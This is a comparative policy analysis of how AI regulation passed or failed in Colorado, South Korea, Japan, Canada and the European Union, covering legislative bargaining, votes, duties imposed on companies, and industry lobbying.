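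Polis blamed the deadlock partly on an earlier task force having argued in public, so he assembled a new working group that met in private from the fall of 2025. Its members came from technology companies, other businesses, unions and the legal profession. The group released a draft on 17 March 2026. All its members had endorsed it, according to The Sum & Substance's *Once-controversial AI regulatory bill gets unanimous backing in first committee* (2026), but Consumer Finance Monitor notes that they still thought it needed more work. The draft had already dropped the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination and the exception for diversity.

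### The federal lawsuit

On 9 April xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Weiser in federal court to block SB 24-205. It argued that choosing training data and writing a model's instructions are forms of expression, so the state could not make xAI build Colorado's views on fairness into its model, Grok. It also objected to the law reaching a company with no office in the state. The complaint made six constitutional claims in all, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* (2026).

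The US government joined the case on 24 April, four months after the president criticized Colorado's law in an order on state AI laws. In its complaint, the government relied only on the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. It argued that a company required to prevent unequal results will adjust its software by race or sex to even them out, and that doing so is itself discrimination. It also argued that the law's diversity exception made the same conduct lawful or unlawful depending on which group gained. The Justice Department (2026) used openly partisan terms in a press release, accusing Colorado of forcing companies to build "woke DEI ideology" (diversity, equity and inclusion) into their products.

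No court has ruled on these arguments, because Weiser agreed to pause enforcement. On 27 April a magistrate judge ordered him not to investigate or punish any violation of SB 24-205 that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. The order also covers any replacement passed in the same legislative session. xAI has 28 days to file its request after the state finishes writing the rules implementing the law.

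The suit probably made legislators more eager to finish, but it cannot have caused the main changes to the law, because the working group had published them three weeks before xAI filed.

### The replacement, duty by duty

Rodriguez introduced SB 26-189 on 1 May 2026, with the session due to end on 13 May. The Senate passed it on 7 May and the House on 9 May. The Senate then accepted the House's amendments, and Polis signed the bill on 14 May. The table compares the two laws' main duties, as summarized by the Colorado General Assembly.

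| | SB 24-205 (2024) | SB 26-189 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| General duty | Reasonable care to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination | None, though existing discrimination law still applies |
| What developers give deployers | A disclosure statement and the documents needed for an impact assessment | Intended uses, categories of training data, known limits, instructions for use and human review |
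| Reports to the attorney general | From developers and deployers, within 90 days of discovering discrimination | None |
| Public statements on systems and their risks | From developers and deployers | None |
| Deployers' internal checks | Risk-management program, impact assessment, yearly review | None, but developers and deployers must keep records for three years |
| Notice to the person | When a system makes a decision or is a substantial factor in it | Clear notice when the person first deals with the system |
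| After an unfavorable decision | Correction of data, and an appeal with human review if technically feasible | An explanation of the system's role within 30 days, access to personal data and its correction, and "meaningful" human review |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only, with 60 days to fix a violation first if a fix is possible (until 2030) |

SB 26-189 requires a little more than notification, though press accounts called it a notification law. A deployer that turns someone down must still give that person an explanation and, on request, a human review. The larger change is that companies no longer have to search for discrimination in their own systems before and during use, as SB 24-205 required. The search now begins when a rejected applicant asks questions.

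The new law also covers fewer systems. The technology must "materially influence" a decision, which Cole describes as a higher bar than being a "substantial factor" in it. The legislature tightened the working group's draft in one respect, cutting the time companies have to fix a violation from 90 days to 60. Rodriguez also insisted that the right to fix violations expire.

### Which deletions won the votes

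Negotiators removed the disputed duties before Rodriguez introduced the bill, so the roll calls don't show how many votes each deletion won. Participants' statements suggest that removing the impact assessments mattered most. Rodriguez wanted to restore them and thought they could give some legal protection to companies that completed them. But he told reporters that they were the main issue for venture capitalists and start-ups, which would find the work harder than large AI companies would. He dropped the idea to preserve the agreement. Working group members repeatedly asked legislators to change nothing else, and the backers of a House floor proposal to go beyond the deal withdrew it.

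In 2024, the Colorado Hospital Association, the Colorado Technology Association and the state branch of the American Civil Liberties Union all asked for amendments to SB 24-205. With the assessments gone, all three supported SB 26-189 at its first hearing on 5 May 2026, as did associations of teachers and school executives. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB26-189* (2026) lists 12 witnesses in support, 10 who wanted amendments, one neutral and none opposed.

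Republican senators Mark Baisley, Janice Rich and Rod Pelton, who had voted against SB 24-205 when it first passed the Senate, also cosponsored its replacement. Baisley, one of the legislature's firmest opponents of regulation, did so because industry leaders "can live with this", according to The Sum & Substance's *AI bill heads to governor with bipartisan backing*. The Senate vote was 34–1, with Democrats unanimous and Republicans split 11–1, a gap of 8 points between the parties' support. In the House, Democrats voted 43–0 and Republicans 14–6, based on matching parties to the names listed for the Colorado General Assembly's vote. The House gap was 30 points, down from 76.

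These margins overstate how many legislators wanted to regulate AI. If SB 26-189 had failed, the stricter existing law would have taken effect on 30 June unless the legislature delayed it again. Republicans who wanted no AI law therefore had a good reason to vote yes. So did Democrats such as Representative Javier Mabrey, who thought the bill did "nowhere near enough" but preferred some regulation to none. Without the earlier law, the same text might well have lost Republican votes.

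### Discrimination or the burden on deployers?

One explanation for the first law's failure is that it was about discrimination. This fits the research on framing and the 2024 House vote, in which only two Republicans supported the bill. It also fits the response of the Justice Department, which attacked the law's purpose and hardly mentioned its paperwork.

The House vote is weak evidence, however, that the law's focus on discrimination caused the opposition, because Republicans would also have opposed a costly law on business that had nothing to do with race or sex. The behavior of Democrats is better evidence. They should have defended the law if discrimination was the problem, but a Democratic governor and attorney general led the campaign to delay it. Polis endorsed the law's aim and complained about compliance in the same letter. Hospitals and schools, which had no evident objection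 to preventing discrimination, accepted the replacement once it required less of them.

SB 26-189 still addresses discrimination. It leaves companies liable under the state's existing anti-discrimination law and sets out how courts should divide fault between developer and deployer. Nearly every senator and 70 percent of the Republicans voting in the House supported the bill. That spring, Connecticut's legislature also passed a law against AI bias that deals mostly with employment, so a narrower discrimination law could still pass.

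The burden on deployers explains more of what happened between 2024 and 2026. Colorado's hospitals, bankers, insurers and school executives already had associations that lobby at the Capitol every year, and many of their members are large employers in legislators' own districts. This made it easier for them to organize against the law, even though each hospital or bank had less at stake than a large AI developer would if the whole burden fell on a few firms. The state government was also a deployer, which is why the governor's technology office was among those asking for changes.

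A frontier law does not apply to these organizations or to start-ups, whose complaints did much to get the impact assessments removed. This helps the law politically, but only to a degree, because a few rich companies can still be powerful opponents. Technology associations and AI firms were also prominent in the Colorado fight, so local deployers alone do not explain the outcome.

The case can't fully separate the two explanations, because the working group removed the duty to prevent discrimination and the costly assessments at the same time, after making the talks private and as a deadline approached. Colorado's 2021 insurance law, which split the parties, also both addressed discrimination and imposed costs on business. Most likely, cost and liability turned Democrats and local institutions against SB 24-205, and its language about discrimination later made it a target for the federal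 government.

### Too weak, or unworkable before?

Critics of the replacement think the legislature removed the part most likely to prevent harm. Mariana Olaizola Rosenblat, a policy adviser at a New York University center for human rights in business, argued in a report carried by the Miami Herald that assessments can catch bias before it deprives someone of medical care or a loan, and that being burdensome does not make them bad. Relying on individuals is also difficult because bias in software is usually a pattern across many decisions, and a rejected applicant sees only one. The right to correct her data will not help her if the data are accurate but the system weighs them unfairly.

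Dennis Dougherty, director of the Colorado AFL-CIO, told a House committee that the bill might be the best the state could do but should not be a model for others. His federation also wanted to remove the 60-day period for fixing violations. Jed Brown, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Boulder, expected more complaints than the attorney general's staff could handle and asked for a right to sue under the new law. People can still bring a discrimination claim under older laws, but they cannot sue a company for failing to give them notice or an explanation.

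Some critics thought the first law unworkable because of its economic cost. Business leaders said companies were hesitating to grow in Colorado, and the Colorado Chamber of Commerce's news site, The Sum & Substance, attributes the software company Palantir's departure to the law. Jim Samuel, who studies AI at Rutgers University, made a more basic argument. He said that data about human decisions contain human bias and that attempts to adjust the data will have unintended effects, so it is better to explain decisions and act when discrimination comes to light. This is a fair objection to promising software free of bias, but it is less persuasive against SB 24-205, which required reasonable care, not perfect results.

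Neither side had evidence of how the first law worked in practice, because no company ever had to comply with it. Travis Hall of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, took a middle position. He compared the old rules to walking and the new ones to crawling, but still saw some basis for holding companies to account.

The argument has since moved to the rules the attorney general must write. In October 2026 Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce asked that no obligation apply until at least 12 months after the rules are final. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, also complained that the state had published no estimate of compliance costs. The attorney general's department had kept the start date of 1 January 2027 and offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations".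 The privacy group EPIC and two other consumer organizations asked for stronger rules at the same stage.

Companies may still get some of the delay they wanted. The April court order also covers SB 26-189, whose duties start in January. Under the order, the attorney general cannot act on violations that occur before the court rules on xAI's request or within two weeks after the ruling. xAI had not filed that request by mid-November 2026.

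## South Korea and Japan: promotion and safety in one law

South Korea's AI Basic Act covers many of the same decisions as Colorado's first law, including hiring and lending, yet only one member of the National Assembly voted against it. Unlike either Colorado law, it also supports the industry it regulates, with research money, data centers, training data and help for start-ups. Japan's AI Promotion Act, which passed five months later, offers similar support and imposes hardly any duties.

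South Korea and Japan both kept the duties in their laws light. Legislators may have voted yes because the laws put little burden on anyone, rather than because the duties were bundled with measures to promote AI.

### Korea's first attempt

Korean governments first treated AI as an industrial matter. *South Korea's Evolving AI Regulations* (Lee, 2025) describes a 2019 national strategy that aimed to make the country the world's third most competitive digital economy by 2030. The risks drew attention in 2021, when the chatbot iLuda went offline within two weeks of its launch after making racist remarks, and its developer turned out to have trained it on private messages without the users' consent.

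A member of South Korea's 21st National Assembly (2020 to 2024) first proposed a general AI law in July 2020, according to the OECD's *Basic Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Other members followed with their own versions, and seven bills were merged into one in February 2023. *Bridging the Global Divide in AI Regulation* (2023) explains that the merged bill would have required companies using AI in "high-risk" fields to tell users they were doing so and take steps to make the systems safe and trustworthy.

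The merged bill already combined industrial support with safety, even in its title, but it never passed. Some commentators thought it copied the European Union and underrated Korean companies' ability to compete through innovation. The National Human Rights Commission, a state body, wanted it to be more like the EU's law, and in July 2023 asked for a longer list of high-risk fields, rules that applied before a system went into use, suspension orders and human rights impact assessments.

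The bill's supporters started from the principle "permit first, regulate later", and Andrews reports that concerns about generative AI and deepfakes kept the bill from passing. It lapsed when the Assembly's term ended in May 2024. The law that eventually passed is somewhat stricter. It does not contain that principle, and it requires companies to label AI-generated content.

### Nineteen bills and 260 votes

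Members of the next Assembly introduced 19 AI bills within six months. The law firm Shin & Kim's *AI 기본법 제정안 국회 본회의 통과* (2024) counts five from the ruling People Power Party, twelve from the opposition and two sponsored jointly. Because members on each side had sponsored many of the bills, neither side could dismiss an AI law as the other's project. The Assembly's science and technology committee merged the bills and approved the result unanimously on 26 November 2024, according to Yulchon's *The National Assembly Passed the Framework Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

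A week later President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law, and on 14 December the Assembly impeached him. On 17 December the Legislation and Judiciary Committee, which reviews other committees' bills before the final vote, took up the AI bill. The crisis came up immediately, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Passes Judiciary Committee*. Kim Yong-min, of the opposition Democratic Party, objected that the bill exempted AI for defense and national security and let a presidential decree define the exemption. He said someone had tracked legislators' locations during the recent "insurrection", and asked whether AI could be used that way. The science minister, Yoo Sang-im, replied that a basic act should stay basic and that separate legislation could deal with defense if necessary.

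Park Jun-tae of the People Power Party objected to the science ministry's new power to investigate companies, which he said was not in the original bills. A culture ministry official then asked for a requirement that AI companies disclose lists of training data, which would have helped writers and artists find out whether the companies had used their work. Kim Hyun, a Democrat, called the request unacceptable, and Yoo said that the government had settled the matter that morning. The committee approved the bill without the disclosure requirement.

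One Democrat wanted the law to reach further, another opposed a new burden on developers, and the clearest objection to enforcement came from the ruling party. These positions do not fit a simple trade between the parties of industrial support for safety. Much of the disagreement was between ministries, or between the Assembly and outside groups.

On 26 December the full Assembly passed the bill by 260 votes to 1, with three abstentions, according to Asia Business Daily's *Passage of AI Basic Act and Abolition of Dantong Act*. These totals show consensus even without a count by party. At least 68 of the People Power Party's 108 members voted yes, because only 40 of the Assembly's 300 members were absent, abstained or voted no.

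The parties were hostile to each other when the Assembly passed the AI Basic Act. The next day, it impeached the acting president, Han Duck-soo, as well. On the same afternoon as the AI vote, it passed a bill that freed schools from having to adopt AI textbooks, a flagship project of Yoon's government. The People Power Party opposed that bill, and Han's successor, Choi Sang-mok, vetoed it on 21 January 2025. The government promulgated the AI Basic Act the same day, according to *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI*. The textbook bill targeted a program that the parties were already fighting over, whereas the AI Basic Act left such programs alone. This is good evidence that existing quarrels matter more to a bill's fate than the subject of AI or general hostility between parties.

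### What the act offers and requires

The act supports AI broadly. The science minister must write a national plan every three years, and the government may fund research, set technical standards, supply training data, promote data centers and help small companies, start-ups and exporters. The president chairs a national AI committee, and most of its members must come from outside government. The act also gives an AI safety institute a legal basis. Choi points out that the promotion provisions define AI widely, while the regulation mainly covers high-impact and generative systems.

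"High-impact" systems are those that could seriously affect life, safety or basic rights in listed fields. Lee's list includes energy, drinking water, health care, nuclear facilities, hiring, loans, transport, public decisions and the assessment of school pupils. The table lists the main duties and penalties as Shin & Kim describe them.

| Duty | Who must comply | What happens if they do not |
|---|---|---|
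| Tell users in advance that a product runs on high-impact or generative AI | Deployers | Fine of up to 30 million won |
| Label AI-generated content, including deepfakes | Companies offering it | Investigation and an order to stop or correct; a fine for ignoring the order |
| Identify, assess and reduce the risks of very large models, and report to the ministry | Companies responsible for those models | The same |
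| Manage risks, explain the system, protect users, provide human oversight and keep records | Companies responsible for high-impact AI | The same |
| Assess effects on basic rights | Deployers of high-impact AI | No penalty, because they need only make an effort |
| Appoint a representative in Korea | Large foreign companies | Fine of up to 30 million won |

Thirty million won was about $21,760 in mid-2025, close to the $20,000 maximum under Colorado's first law. But Colorado can count each affected consumer as a separate violation, so the total could reach millions of dollars. In Korea, a company that neglects its risk management can be fined only if it disobeys an order the ministry issues after an investigation. The act also bans no uses of AI, unlike the EU's law.

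One provision combines promotion with safety. When state agencies buy high-impact AI, they must give preference to products whose makers have assessed the effects on basic rights. A company can thus gain business by taking a precaution that the law does not require. This bundling is more specific than putting subsidies and duties in the same law, but it only appeals to companies that sell to the state.

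The act also leaves several of the hardest disputes to other laws, including those over defense, the disclosure of training data, and sexual deepfakes. Sexual deepfakes had caused a national emergency in August 2024, and the Assembly had dealt with them that September in a separate criminal law, which made even viewing them punishable by up to three years in prison. Postponing a dispute is a different way to win votes than weakening a duty, but it has the same immediate effect on companies.

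### Too little protection, or too much paperwork

Civil society groups wanted stronger duties both before and after the vote. Four organizations asked the Assembly for more safety measures while the bill was pending, according to MLex's *South Korea civil society groups demand AI law contain more safety*. In June 2025, after the Democrat Lee Jae-myung became president, five groups objected that the new government was still putting AI promotion first. They included the Korean Progressive Network and the People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy, according to MLex's *South Korea's AI policy needs more balance, civil society groups say* (2025).

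Yang (2025), in *한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계*, supports these groups' reading of the law, describing the act as a mix of a European model based on rights and an American one based on industry, with more weight on industry. But the groups had little public pressure behind them. According to the introduction to *AI Governance and Information Rights. (Part 2)*, Heinrich Böll Stiftung's interview with Jang Yeo-kyung of the Institute for Digital Rights, the movement has not become a broad one. People enjoy chatbots every day but seldom notice the systems that affect their job applications or welfare payments. Legislators could therefore disappoint the groups with little political risk.

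Companies complained about unclear duties more than about the fines. CCIA (2025), an American technology trade association, argued that the law used the term "AI business" too broadly and that the implementing decree should separate the duties of developers from those of the companies that build services on their models. Lee reports that some critics, including legislators, wanted to postpone the law until January 2029, but they did not succeed.

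The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, criticized bundling more directly. Kim and Omar (2025), in *통합적 접근의 명암*, praise the promotion provisions as a possible model for other countries but argue that putting strategy, support and regulation in one law magnifies the faults of each. They think the computing threshold, the labels and the high-impact category create paperwork without making companies more accountable, which could undo the benefits of the support. They want the Assembly to restructure the act. If they are right, the bundling that made the law easy to pass also made it worse for industry. But companies have obtained long delays in its enforcement, so the law has so far burdened them less than this criticism implies.

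### An amendment, then a year without fines

The Assembly amended the act on 30 December 2025, before it took effect. Members again merged multiple bills, this time nine, and the parties again agreed. Almost all the changes listed in Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Amendment Passes National Assembly* are forms of support. Public bodies must give priority to AI products when buying goods and services, and the law can shield them from liability for damage those products cause. The state may help people on low incomes pay for AI, and it must hear disabled and older people when it makes policy. MLex's *First amendment to South Korea's AI Basic Act approved* (2025) notes that much of the amendment gave a legal basis to plans the government had already announced.

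The act took effect on 22 January 2026, and the purchasing rules and the support for disadvantaged users followed on 21 July. The government also adopted its first three-year plan under the act, the National AI Strategy Committee's *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), which aims to make Korea one of the world's top three AI powers. The plan's twelve areas include computing, talent, defense and "regulatory innovation", and none has "safety" in its title.

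Enforcement of the duties has been much slower. The ministry is imposing no fines for at least the first year, and in late October 2026 it still had not issued two notices explaining how to comply. It had published only drafts of them, one on high-impact systems in March and one on the safety of very large models in July. Park (2026) writes in the newspaper Busan Ilbo (*사내용 AI까지 규제?*) that companies cannot tell what to prepare.

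By September the ministry's help desk had received 461 online inquiries, according to *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전* (Cho, 2026). The largest group, 212, concerned notices and labels, and 117 were about whether a system counted as high-impact. Even the labeling duty is harder to apply than it sounds. A company may use a mark that only machines can read, but it must then tell users at least once, in words or speech, that AI made the content.

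It is also unclear who must obey the law. In October, the Federation of Korean Industries, a lobby for large companies, sent the ministry 19 requests. One was to exempt tools that companies use only internally, unless they are high-impact. Another was to require developers to give deployers the information they need, since developers now need only make an effort to do so. Developers and deployers disagreed over the same question in Colorado, but in Korea they began to argue about it in earnest after the law had passed.

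The lawyer Kang Ji-won sees the opposite danger in the law's treatment of internal tools. A bank that screens loans with its own software provides its customers with loans, not AI. *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (Kim, 2026) reports Kang's warning that such a bank might claim to fall outside the act and not tell applicants about the software. They would then have no reason to challenge the result. If that reading prevailed, the act would fail to cover loan screening, one of the uses it lists by name.

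*고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (Ahn, 2026) describes nine amendment bills that legislators introduced between 22 June and 3 August 2026. The legislators' party does not reliably predict what they propose. Kim Seong-won of the People Power Party wants the state to designate and manage models that threaten national security. Kim Woo-young, a Democrat, would drop the labeling duty for minor edits such as color correction. Another Democrat's bill would make companies set limits on what AI agents may do. The small Progressive Party wants software that assigns work to employees to count as high-impact.

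The government prefers clearer rules to new duties. On 6 November its AI strategy committee decided that ministries should amend the AI Basic Act or other existing laws before writing new ones. It made exceptions for a few subjects, the first of which was defense, the gap Kim Yong-min had complained about two years earlier. The committee wanted some order because members of the current Assembly had introduced 477 bills mentioning AI in 29 months, compared with 170 in the previous Assembly's four years (Kim, 2026, *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*). Arguments over AI law have continued since the consensus of December 2024, and many are now about the basic act.

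### Japan: bargaining before the Diet votes

In Japan, most of the bargaining over a government bill happens before it reaches the Diet. A ministry writes the draft, often after an expert panel has reported, and the Cabinet Legislation Bureau checks it against existing law. The draft then goes to the Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), which has led almost every government since 1955. LDP legislators who specialize in the subject review it first, followed by the party's Policy Research Council and then its General Council, which by custom decides unanimously. The LDP's coalition partner, which in early 2025 was Komeito, holds its own review. The cabinet adopts the bill only after these reviews, and party discipline obliges the ruling parties' members to vote for it.

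A company that dislikes a draft therefore has good reason to approach the ministry or the party's specialists early. If it persuades them, the roll-call vote will not show what they cut from the bill.

Japan considered a stricter law. In February 2024 an LDP project team outlined binding duties for developers of the most powerful models, including safety testing and reports to the government, with penalties for violations. The government's expert panel took a milder approach in its interim report of February 2025, which recommended relying on existing laws and voluntary measures where possible. The cabinet approved the bill for the AI Promotion Act on 28 February.

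The government could not pass the bill alone, because the ruling LDP and Komeito had won only 215 of the 465 lower house seats in October 2024. The lower house approved the bill on 24 April 2025 and the upper house on 28 May. Both ruling parties voted for it, as did the largest opposition party, the Constitutional Democrats, and two parties of the center and right, the Japan Innovation Party and the Democratic Party for the People. Opposition came from the left, chiefly the Japanese Communist Party, which argued that the bill put competitiveness ahead of people's rights and relied largely on voluntary action to address the risks of AI. Diet members nearly always vote with their party, so these party positions explain almost all of the votes.

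Japan's law passed by consensus in the sense that the major blocs supported it. The ruling parties' internal review secured the votes of the LDP and Komeito. The Constitutional Democrats took no part in that review, so their support is better evidence that the content was widely acceptable.

### Cooperation without penalties

The Cabinet Office's one-page outline, *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律（AI法）の概要*, presents the act as a response to Japan's lag in developing and using AI and to many citizens' anxiety about it. It ends with the aim of making Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI. The act also puts promotion first. It requires the state to support research, shared facilities and education, and a headquarters of the whole cabinet, led by the prime minister, prepares a national plan.

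Japan's act gives companies one general duty, to cooperate with the government's measures. The government may collect information, investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and interests, and give companies guidance and advice. The act sets no fine for ignoring this advice. Ministers said they could publish a company's name in serious cases. This may matter more in Japan than elsewhere, because large companies there often depend on good relations with ministries. Existing laws on crime, privacy and copyright still apply, and the act provides for a later review.

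Japan already had voluntary AI guidelines for businesses, which two ministries issued in April 2024 and which cover safety, fairness, privacy and accountability (*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, 2026). The new act therefore made little immediate difference to what companies had to do. It mainly gave the government's existing approach a legal basis and a central office.

The headquarters first met in September 2025, once the whole act was in force. In December it issued new guidelines on responsible development and use, and the cabinet adopted the first national plan. Guidance had an early test in January 2026, when users of the social network X were making sexual images of real people with its chatbot, Grok. The Japanese government asked X to prevent this. The company restricted the feature that month, but regulators in other countries, including some that can impose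 large fines, were also demanding changes, so the case is weak evidence of what Japan's guidance could have achieved alone.

### Canada: two sets of duties in one bill

Canada also put AI regulation into a larger package, but the rest of the package regulated business too. The Liberal government introduced Bill C-27 in June 2022. Its first two parts would have replaced the privacy law for private companies and created a tribunal to hear privacy cases. The third, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, would have required companies to assess and reduce the risks of high-impact systems and to publish descriptions of those systems.

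The penalties were far heavier than Korea's. A company that broke these rules could be fined up to 10 million Canadian dollars or 3 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever was greater. For the worst offenses, such as knowingly releasing a system likely to cause serious harm, the limits rose to 25 million dollars or 5 percent, and individuals could go to prison. The bill left the definition of a high-impact system to later regulations, so companies knew how large the fines could be but not whether the law would apply to them.

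Civil society groups also complained that the government had not consulted the public before introducing the bill, that it did not cover most government uses of AI, and that the ministry in charge of promoting the industry would also regulate it. In late 2023 the minister, François-Philippe Champagne, proposed extensive amendments, including a list of high-impact uses and new duties for general-purpose systems. These answered some of the criticism, but they left the committee studying a bill that its sponsor wanted to rewrite.

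The Speaker of Canada's House of Commons ruled that members would vote separately on the AI part of the bill at second reading, the vote on a bill's general principle, so they did not have to accept or reject the parts together. Both parts passed that stage in April 2023. Combining the AI act with privacy provisions then hurt it in committee, where members worked through the privacy provisions first, got stuck on them in 2024, and never reached the AI act. The bill died when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau ended the parliamentary session on 6 January 2025.

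Many other bills also died when the session ended, so it isn't certain that this one would have failed with more time. But it had already spent two and a half years in Parliament, and the next government chose not to revive it in the same form. Canada had meanwhile promised 2.4 billion dollars for AI in its 2024 budget, most of it for computing power, so supporters of the industry could have the money without voting for the safety duties.

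### Did promotion win the votes?

Canada's C-27 tied AI duties to privacy duties rather than to benefits, so its failure does not refute the bundling argument. Its failure does show that covering more subjects does not by itself win a bill support. The table compares C-27 with five other bills that differ in both the promotion they offer and the duties they impose.

| Bill | Promotion provisions | Main duties on companies | Result |
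|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, merged bill of 2023 | Extensive | Notice and safety measures in high-risk fields | Lapsed in 2024 |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Extensive | Notice, labels and risk management, with low fines | Passed 260–1 |
| Japan, AI Promotion Act | Extensive | Cooperation with the government | Passed with the support of most parties |
| Canada, Artificial Intelligence and Data Act | None | Risk management and disclosure, with high fines | Died in committee |
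| Colorado, SB 26-189 | None | Notice, explanation and human review | Passed 57–6 and 34–1 |
| California, SB 1047 | Public computing plan | Audits, shutdown ability and limits on release | Passed by a party-split vote, then vetoed |

Promotion provisions were not enough in Korea in 2023 or in California, and Colorado's second law passed by consensus without any. Light duties fit more of these results. All three laws that passed by consensus had them, and the two bills with the heaviest duties failed. Korea's 2023 bill is the exception, since a mild bill can still run out of time or draw objections from people who think it too mild.

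The bargaining over Korea's law also supports the view that it passed by consensus because its duties were weak. If support for industry had been enough to make real burdens acceptable, the Assembly should have been able to add some. Instead, with the promotion provisions unchanged throughout the final debate, it rejected the disclosure of training data and reduced impact assessments, which the Human Rights Commission had wanted, to a duty to make an effort.

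Bundling may still have had the more modest effect of getting the safety duties onto the agenda. Both major Korean parties wanted a law to support AI, as their rival bills show, and the amendment of December 2025 showed that they could agree on support with hardly any new duties attached. The groups that wanted rules on high-impact systems had little influence, so those rules might have waited for years if they had not been attached to a popular measure. Light penalties may then have kept opponents from removing them. The votes alone cannot confirm this explanation, because the Assembly never voted on promotion and safety separately.

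A law that opens with national plans and research funding also presents AI as a matter of competitiveness, on which Korean and Japanese parties already agreed. This makes it hard to separate the funding's effect on support from the effect of the framing. American roll calls from 2019 to 2022 give some reason to doubt that funding wins votes, since Republicans were no more supportive than Democrats of bills to develop the AI industry. Texas nonetheless included a regulatory sandbox, a supervised space for testing products, in its AI law.

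Weak duties don't fully explain consensus either. Illinois's frontier law requires yearly audits, a heavier duty than anything in the Korean or Japanese act, yet no member of the Illinois House voted against it. Korea's act, like Colorado's first law, covers banks, hospitals, employers and small software firms, which may be why Korea's National Assembly kept the duties so light.

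## The European Union: bargaining before the vote

The EU AI Act imposes much heavier duties than the Korean or Japanese law. It bans some uses of AI outright, and the largest fines reach 35 million euros or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The European Parliament still passed it by a wide margin, and the governments of all 27 member states approved it. But four months before the Parliament's vote, France, Germany and Italy had tried to keep binding rules for the most capable models out of the law. Two years after the vote, the EU postponed the duties on high-risk systems.

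### How an EU law is made

Once the Commission proposes a law, Parliament works out its position under one or two rapporteurs, the members who draft its amendments and later negotiate for it. National officials work out the Council's position under a presidency that passes to another country every six months. Small teams from both bodies then meet the Commission in closed talks called trilogues to agree on a common text.

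In Parliament, the agreed text is usually put to a vote as a single amendment replacing everything else. If it passes, rival amendments fall without a vote. A member who dislikes one chapter must accept the whole law, reject it or abstain, and rejecting it can waste years of negotiation. Few deals fail at this stage. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2025), Parliament and the Council settled 86 percent of laws at first reading, the earliest formal stage, between 2019 and 2024.

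Members of Parliament sit in political groups of like-minded national parties, and the centrist groups write most of the deals. *Do political agreements matter?* (Costa and Marié, 2023) notes that a coalition of left and right adopts most texts. A wide margin is thus normal for EU law and is only weak evidence about AI in particular. *The impact of informalisation* (Bressanelli, Koop and Reh, 2016) studied roll calls on laws from 1999 to 2011 and found that centrist groups, but no others, voted more cohesively on texts settled early. A plausible reason is that centrist groups have the most to lose if a deal they negotiated collapses.

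Agreement in the Council is harder still to interpret. According to Novak (2014), about 80 percent of its decisions under qualified majority appear unanimous in public records. In *The Silence of Ministers* (Novak, 2013), she argues that ministers who expect to lose often keep quiet, because a recorded "no" would show voters at home that they had failed to defend the national interest. In *Decisions made by consensus in the Council of the European Union*, Häge (2013) argues that governments form coalitions large enough to block a law, and that the compromise between those coalitions gives every state a reason to vote yes. Both explanations partly fit the AI Act.

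### From product safety to foundation models

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 as a product safety law for the single market. The maker of a high-risk system would check it against common requirements before selling it, as makers of lifts and toys do. It could then sell the system in every member state. This framing offered industry one set of rules instead of 27. It also placed AI in a policy area where the parties seldom fight and no single government has a veto.

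Parliament changed that framing. According to Chun and colleagues, members insisted on adding fundamental rights protections to the product safety rules, despite pressure from the Commission. Most of the argument in the first two years was about which uses counted as high-risk, what the makers of those systems had to do, and who would check them.

The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 raised a problem the proposal had not addressed. A general-purpose model has no single use, so a law that sorts systems by use cannot easily classify it. The Council's position of December 2022 applied some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems but left the difficult details to the Commission. In March 2023 Parliament's rapporteurs, the Italian Social Democrat Brando Benifei and the Romanian liberal Dragoș Tudorache, went further and suggested treating systems that write complex text without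 human oversight as high-risk. Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat, objected that this would cover many harmless activities.

Parliament adopted a compromise in June 2023, by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions. The text no longer treated general-purpose systems as high-risk by default. It created a separate category for "foundation models", which companies can adapt to many tasks. Developers of these models would have to show that they had addressed foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. If the models generated text or images, developers would also have to disclose that content came from AI and summarize the copyrighted material in their training data.

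### What the companies asked for

OpenAI had started lobbying before ChatGPT came out. In September 2022 it sent EU officials a seven-page paper, which Perrigo (2023) obtained for *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*. In the paper, OpenAI argued that GPT-3, its main language model at the time, was not in itself high-risk. It also asked officials to drop an amendment covering systems whose output could pass for human work, and to exempt uses such as drafting job descriptions or exam questions. Parliament's June 2023 text left out the amendment and included an exemption close to what OpenAI wanted.

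The documents show that OpenAI got much of what it asked for, but they don't show that its paper was the reason. Microsoft and Google had also argued that the duties should fall on whoever uses a model for a risky purpose, and members like Voss had their own doubts.

Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) documents the wider lobbying effort. The group campaigns against corporate lobbying and wanted a stricter law, but its figures come from Parliament's register. Members reported 277 meetings about AI between January and mid-October 2023, including 185 with companies or trade associations and about a tenth with civil society. Meetings peaked in March, when the rapporteurs made their high-risk proposal. These counts measure access rather than influence, and companies would also ask for more meetings if they were losing.

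In October 2023 the negotiators were considering a special tier for the most capable models, with regular checks by independent auditors. Microsoft wanted the rules to cover only that tier, while Google asked the negotiators to reject it. Microsoft, Google and Meta all opposed having to disclose copyrighted training material. Meta also sent governments a 134-page table of suggested wording, laid out like the negotiators' working document.

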